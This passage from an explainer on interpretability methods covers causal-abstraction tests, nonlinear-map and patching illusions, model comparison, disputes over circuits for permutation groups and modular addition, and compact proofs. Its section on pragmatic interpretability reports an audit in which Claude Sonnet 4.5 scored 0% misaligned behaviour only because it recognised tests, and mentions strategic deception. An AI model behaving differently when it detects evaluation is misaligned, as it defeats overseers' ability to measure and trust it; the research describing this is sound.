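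In a post on the Alignment Forum, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev showed that each of these tests accepts some explanations that another rejects. Three of their examples, adapted to the sum, are:

| Explanation | Interchange accuracy | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an imaginary step, a × c, in a part that is always zero | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Includes only one of two identical copies of a + b, which the network averages | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
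| Describes every part as storing all the values it receives | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The imaginary step passes the two tests that use only the output, because nothing depends on it. But no translation can turn a constant zero into a × c, so the step fails the local test.

With two copies, swapping one gives an average of (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 and an output of 9 instead of 12. The local test can miss this because the copies always have the same value on ordinary runs. Causal scrubbing accepts the last explanation because it can swap activations only between inputs whose stored values all match, so the swaps have no effect.

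An explanation that meets the full definition of causal abstraction also passes the interchange and local tests. The reverse is not true in general, although perfect interchange accuracy is enough to meet the definition when the algorithm has only one hidden variable.

The tests also differ in how heavily they penalize small errors. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the explanation is the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local test measures little error. But the pendulum is chaotic, so small errors grow until the two simulations give completely different positions, and the explanation would do badly on the other two tests.

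The strictest option is to require an explanation to pass every test. Jenner is not convinced this is desirable, because stricter tests can require larger explanations and nobody knows how much stricter tests help on unusual inputs.

### If the translation can be anything

In a real network, a + b may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to find it by rotating the activation space, swapping some of the rotated coordinates between runs, and adjusting the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), DAS, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis all produce linear features, whose values come from projecting the activations onto a line.

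The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer retains enough information to recover the input.
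- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.

The sum shows roughly how this works. If a layer retains a, b and c, a complicated enough map can recover them, compute b + c, and put the result in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts. The same network would therefore pass as computing either (a + b) + c or a + (b + c).

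The researchers then trained such maps. In one task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for two algorithms fell in the last of three layers, which seemed to show where the network stored the intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

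They also tested the IOI task on Pythia models, using an algorithm with one hidden variable for whether the repeated name came first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but nonlinear maps also matched the algorithm to the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, and reached a 100% match on randomly initialised models. This result goes further than the theorem because these networks couldn't do the task.

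One important exception was an algorithm that just copied the first vector before computing the answer. It stayed at about 50% accuracy on the equality task, even with nonlinear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps. The other was that the IOI maps had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

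#### Ways to restrict the map

Testing on new inputs is therefore one safeguard. Researchers could also compare the accuracy of simple and complicated maps, or measure how much a map can memorise. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier researchers proposed similar remedies for probes without settling how complex a probe should be. The random-network control that Méloux and colleagues recommend would also help.

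Researchers usually restrict the maps to linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress on the IOI task, while the most complicated map was nearly perfect throughout training. This makes linear maps look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring them.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. That supports assuming linearity by default, but researchers have mostly used tools that can find only linear features.

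Constructive abstraction is stricter because it requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own separate group of variables in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) justifies this requirement by noting that two models can agree under every corresponding intervention even when we can't tell from that agreement where the network represents each variable. But if the network's variables are its neurons, the requirement rules out any computation spread over overlapping sets of neurons.

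### Can a linear patch create its own pathway?

Even linear maps can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect it but is always zero. Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. Patching along a direction v of length 1 adds

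((source − base) · v) v

to the hidden units. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), so with v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ gives the same output. The variation in h₁ has switched on the dormant unit h₂, so the patch appears to find a pathway that the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names in IOI prompts, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after it. MLP neurons are a likely place for this illusion because at least three-quarters of the dimensions in their activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. The researchers measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the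 preference reversed on average:

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

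Most of the MLP direction's effect relied on its "disconnected" part, which cannot affect the output by itself. The residual-stream direction passed the same check under a rougher definition of "disconnected". Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about the geometry of a network's representations. Because only 4.2% of answers changed, they think DAS found no relevant structure in the MLP and so misled no one. They also pointed out that a patch could remove half of the model's preference by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure because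 several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the check for disconnected parts rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of h₃ leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, although h₃ really carries the signal. But this result depends on not rescaling the direction to length 1 afterwards:

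| Direction | Output after patching | Disconnected part removed | Removed and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ mixed | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but it removes the difference. The mixed direction then passes too, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The output depends on only one direction, and removing everything else from either candidate leaves that same direction. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 output dimensions, so the check can be informative there.

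The two sides largely agree about the IOI task. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Their objection is stronger for a second experiment, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and such a direction might only return the source's answer.

#### Comparing the part with the whole

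In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general explanation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect of the opposite sign. In the three-unit network, patching everything raises the output by 4. h₃ and the mixed direction each contribute 4, and the direction in which h₁ rises while h₂ falls contributes −4.

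DAS usually trains on a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect, which favours parts like these. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction, located just before the output, changed the model's judgement of movie reviews three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, which is good evidence that the loss caused most of it.

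They recommend always comparing a learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, since that patch involves no training. But the comparison can mislead if a network uses two pathways that cancel. Patching the whole activation will then show little effect, which will make a correct account of one pathway look exaggerated.

### Comparing two models without interpreting them

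Researchers can sometimes avoid proposing an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva test whether two models solve a task in the same way. They change parts of each model that lie outside its circuit, which produces a variant that should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, each should happen about half the time. The score is

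congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s counts how often a model is at least as close to its own variant, over n rounds of two comparisons each. With ten rounds, a count of 10 gives 1, a count of 12 gives 0.8 and a count of 20 gives 0.

To calibrate the score, the researchers wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. They trained 100 transformers for each algorithm with the technique behind InterpBench. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

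On the IOI task, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 on average against Pythia models, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This matches earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But their activations could also differ for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, such as training data, and the IOI experiment had no control task that both families solve in the same way.

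The method also requires knowing which parts of the model are outside the circuit. For IOI, Sun and Toneva used published circuits, so their result depends on those circuits being correct. The score also compares activations using linear transformations, so it still depends on a choice of which maps to allow.

### What should count as correct?

The choice of test depends partly on what an explanation is for. The most demanding standard is that the explanation should match the model's own steps, which matters most to someone who wants to change a step. Checking for this match requires choosing which units of the model to examine and how to translate them into the explanation's terms, and Sutter and colleagues show how much can depend on that choice.

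Predicting behaviour on new inputs requires neither. Two researchers can use completely different units and still compare their predictions. Testing on new inputs also guards well against memorisation, as the failure of the IOI maps on new names shows. Jenner thinks it is far from obvious that any one of the three intervention tests is the right one for someone who only wants to know how a network will behave in unusual situations. But new inputs cannot distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answer, as with the two models that multiply by different methods.

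In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a third standard, which is to judge even attempts to reverse-engineer a whole network by their results on practical tasks. Their main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a direction associated with test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts and didn't need a circuit.

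The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is probably the best argument for this standard. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but could not tell how useful each improvement was. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

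Researchers can also test understanding directly with a practical task, such as uncovering a goal trained into a model or predicting the effect of an intervention. The team warns that any such task can become a poor target. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this standard will crowd out understanding, because only research that beats simpler methods on a benchmark will survive. A reader of the original post made a related objection, that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories.

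A more immediate problem for choosing between circuits is that an intervention can work without following the model's own steps. Makelov and colleagues studied a method that changes a fact in GPT-2 XL by editing the weights of one MLP, and found that it works much like their misleading patches. This may explain why such edits can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a different answer, but Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a dangerous behaviour might suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use, leaving the original route intact. They have not tested this, but if it happens, checking that the behaviour has stopped would not reveal that the original route remains.

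## Has a dispute between two circuit explanations been settled?

In 2023, two groups of researchers studied the same kind of small network, trained on the same task, and gave different explanations of how it worked. A third group then found that each explanation was partly right. This group gave a fuller explanation, which fits about half of the networks they examined.

The networks learned to combine permutations. A permutation of three objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are six. Swapping the first two letters of ABC gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters. The six permutations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. One member changes nothing, and every member has a member that undoes it. Mathematicians call this combining "multiplication"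 and write xy for doing y first and then x.

Most of the experiments used S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives x and y and has to name xy, so there are 120², or 14,400, possible inputs. It has one hidden layer, and its score for each possible answer z is

score(z) = bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Each neuron i adds a number that depends only on x to a number that depends only on y. The dispute was about how the model gets xy from these sums.

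### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. For three objects, imagine one object at each corner of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and each of these is a 2 × 2 matrix. On this account, the network:

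1. looks up the matrices for x and y
2. uses its neurons to multiply them, which gives the matrix for xy
3. multiplies the result by the inverse of each answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace

The trace is largest for the right answer. With the triangle, it is 2 for the right answer, 0 for three of the wrong ones and −1 for the other two.

If this explanation is correct, the input and output weights should be made up of entries from a few representations, and the scores should follow the traces. In the main S₅ network, two representations accounted for almost all of the variation in the input weights and 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the larger representation's matrix for xy from the neurons' activations made the network perform worse than random guessing. But this matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons.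 Chughtai and colleagues also did not work out how the ReLUs did the multiplication.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues copied the setup and noticed a different pattern. The permutations that leave position 1 alone form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Sorting permutations by where they send position 1 divides them into classes of equal size, which are cosets of this subgroup. Sorting them by which position they send to position 3 gives cosets of another subgroup. Stander and colleagues' account predicts that lᵢ and rᵢ are each constant across a coset.

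Here is such a neuron for three objects. It tests whether xy sends position 1 to position 3:

| | y sends 1 to 1 (r = −2) | y sends 1 to 2 (r = 0) | y sends 1 to 3 (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x sends 1 to 3 (l = 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| x sends 2 to 3 (l = 0) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| x sends 3 to 3 (l = −2) | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when xy sends 1 to 3. The ReLU removes negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those cases. If either neuron is active, xy does not send 1 to 3, and the network lowers the score of every answer that sends 1 to 3. Repeating this test for each pair of positions, nine for three objects and 25 for five, leaves only the right answer.

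In 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, the great majority of neurons had almost exactly one value per coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the simplest representation, which only records whether a permutation is made of an even or odd number of swaps.

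The scores were not enough to decide between the accounts. With three objects, the trace is always one less than the number of objects that xy and z put in the same place, so a network that counted those objects would produce the same pattern of scores as one that multiplied matrices.

### A fuller account

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined, but neither was enough to explain how the neurons work together. The matrix account didn't explain the ReLU step. The coset account was consistent with too many different sets of weights. In the table above, for example, l could take the values 5, 1 and −3 instead, with r taking the opposite values, and the zeros would be in the same places. The coset account also left out the bias, which was large in practice, and didn't explain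 why each neuron used only one representation.

Their own account is based on what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange. The triangle's three corners are an example. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of corners, b and b′, and compares heights measured along a direction shared by the whole circuit:

- l(x) = the height of the corner that x sends to b
- r(y) = −(the height of the corner to which y sends b′)
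- u(z) = −(the overlap between b and the corner to which z sends b′)

If the triangle is tilted so that its corners are at heights 2, 0 and −2, one of these neurons is the neuron in the table. The coset pattern follows because only one corner's position matters, and the matrix pattern follows because the representation's matrices move the corners.

With one neuron for each of the nine pairs, the right answer scores 4, two wrong answers score 1 and the other three score −2, whatever x and y are. The overlap is 1 if the corners are the same and −½ if they differ. The traces account for 80% of the variation in these scores. Some of the 15% that Chughtai and colleagues could not explain may therefore come from the mechanism rather than noise.

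The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first study: networks learned one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A complete circuit therefore needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one, and Wu and colleagues' networks had only 128.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

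Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method uses an explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Running every input gives the exact accuracy without an explanation, but it is slow. A compact proof uses the explanation to handle many inputs at once and assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. A better explanation should therefore lead to a higher guaranteed accuracy or a proof that takes less computation.

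Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with almost 17 million possible inputs. The networks have a single attention head, which pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower one and copies what it attends to. These are some of the average results:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
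|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Split the network into its three paths and assume the worst order of the numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation to group similar inputs | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without a trick that tightens the estimates | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs even less computation, but its guarantee drops much further because it simplifies parts of the network in ways that aren't exactly right. Among proofs that need the same amount of computation, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the simplification more closely. This is evidence that the guarantees partly measure faithfulness. The last two rows show that they also depend on how clever the proof is.

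For S₅, Wu and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that gap.
4. Count an input as proved if the margin is larger.

In the triangle example, the margin is 4 − 1 = 3 for every input, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network. If the real network's weights could reduce that margin by at most 2, the real network must get every input right.

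They trained 100 networks on S₅. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time needed to find the explanation, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the failures were networks that did not fit the account, either because their neurons did not share a single direction or because some pairs of vectors were missing. For the 55 networks without these problems, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The account fitted fewer networks on two other groups: 52 out of 100 for permutations of four objects and 22 out of 100 for the even permutations of five.

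The coset proof guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues report getting no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone, though they give separate figures only for cosets. This doesn't refute the coset account, because they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh, and someone else might write a better proof from the same explanation. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because the proof only works if the real weights are close enough to the idealised ones.

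### Interventions that could not decide

Stander and colleagues had also tested their account by intervening on the networks, and every result matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets. The results still went the same way:

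| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Stander and colleagues had also found it especially telling that the networks' loss fell when they replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, which the matrix account did not predict. But the loss fell in the modulo-53 networks too. Wu and colleagues point out that ReLU(s) equals s/2 plus |s|/2. In their circuit the s/2 terms cancel across neurons, so switching to |s| doubles the useful signal. None of these interventions could distinguish between the two explanations, because networks with and without cosets responded in the same way.

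### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition led to a similar dispute. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. Ten o'clock plus three hours is 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that very similar networks averaged the two points instead of adding their angles, a method they called the pizza. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum.

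For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the scores are:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the pizza method gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line, so the pizza method can't tell what the sum is. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

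The clock method has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed, using two measures:

- Gradient symmetricity is how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two inputs. It should be close to 100% for a pizza, where only the average matters.
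- Distance irrelevance is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of how much it varies among all pairs. It should be low for a pizza.

| | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The researchers also tested the fixed-attention network with only one circle kept at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. This evidence is convincing because the two accounts predicted different results for the same measurements.

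But many networks didn't clearly fit either account. Some networks with partial attention seemed to use the clock algorithm for some circles and the pizza algorithm for others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements largely unexplained.

#### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. Numbers with the same remainder form a coset, and the answer is where the cosets overlap.

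This doesn't work exactly for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors. But a neuron whose activation follows a wave with three cycles between 0 and 59 responds almost equally to 0, 20 and 39. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible sums, and a few frequencies together single out the right one. If the frequencies are random, the number needed, m, only has to satisfy

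m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)) / (ln(π/d) − 1)

Here n is the modulus, p is the required probability of success, and d is the required margin as a fraction of the right answer's score. For a 90% chance of a margin of at least one-tenth, five frequencies are enough when n is 59 and nine when n is 5,900. In experiments, the number of frequencies learned did grow roughly with the logarithm of n for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.

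McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with either a list or a queue, so their claim allows for a real difference between clocks and pizzas. The general algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need, but predicting that 10 + 3 is more vulnerable to noise than 6 + 7 requires knowing that the network uses a pizza.

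They also see approximate cosets as a link to the permutation networks, and say Stander and colleagues refuted the claim that the matrix account applies to all groups. That seems too strong as a verdict on the whole account, since Wu and colleagues found the predicted matrix entries in the same neurons as the cosets. The weakest part of the matrix account is the multiplication step, which Chughtai and colleagues never explained in detail.

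### Why these disputes were easier to decide

Researchers could run every possible input in these tasks, read every weight, and retrain the networks as often as they liked. Mathematicians had also already worked out the structure of the groups. S₅ has only 156 subgroups and seven irreducible representations, so researchers could compare each neuron with all of them. Nobody has a comparable list of possible mechanisms for the IOI task.

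The first two groups had these advantages too and still disagreed. To write a proof, Wu and colleagues had to account for every weight, and they learned which networks they did not understand from where the proof failed. Interventions don't require accounting for every weight, and they don't measure how much an explanation simplifies the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a mechanism, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. But a proof assesses an explanation only for the quantity it bounds. When Wu and colleagues tried to bound the S₅ networks' loss instead of their accuracy, they got no meaningful result.

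These proofs all concern very small networks. Gross and colleagues' transformers had one attention head and no MLP, and Wu and colleagues' networks had one hidden layer and no attention. Larger networks have more parts whose small errors could add up. If 100 parts are each off by 1 in random directions, the total error is typically about 10, but without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their one-layer transformers. When they simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless. They suggest that future work could estimate the typical error instead, but the result would not be a guarantee.
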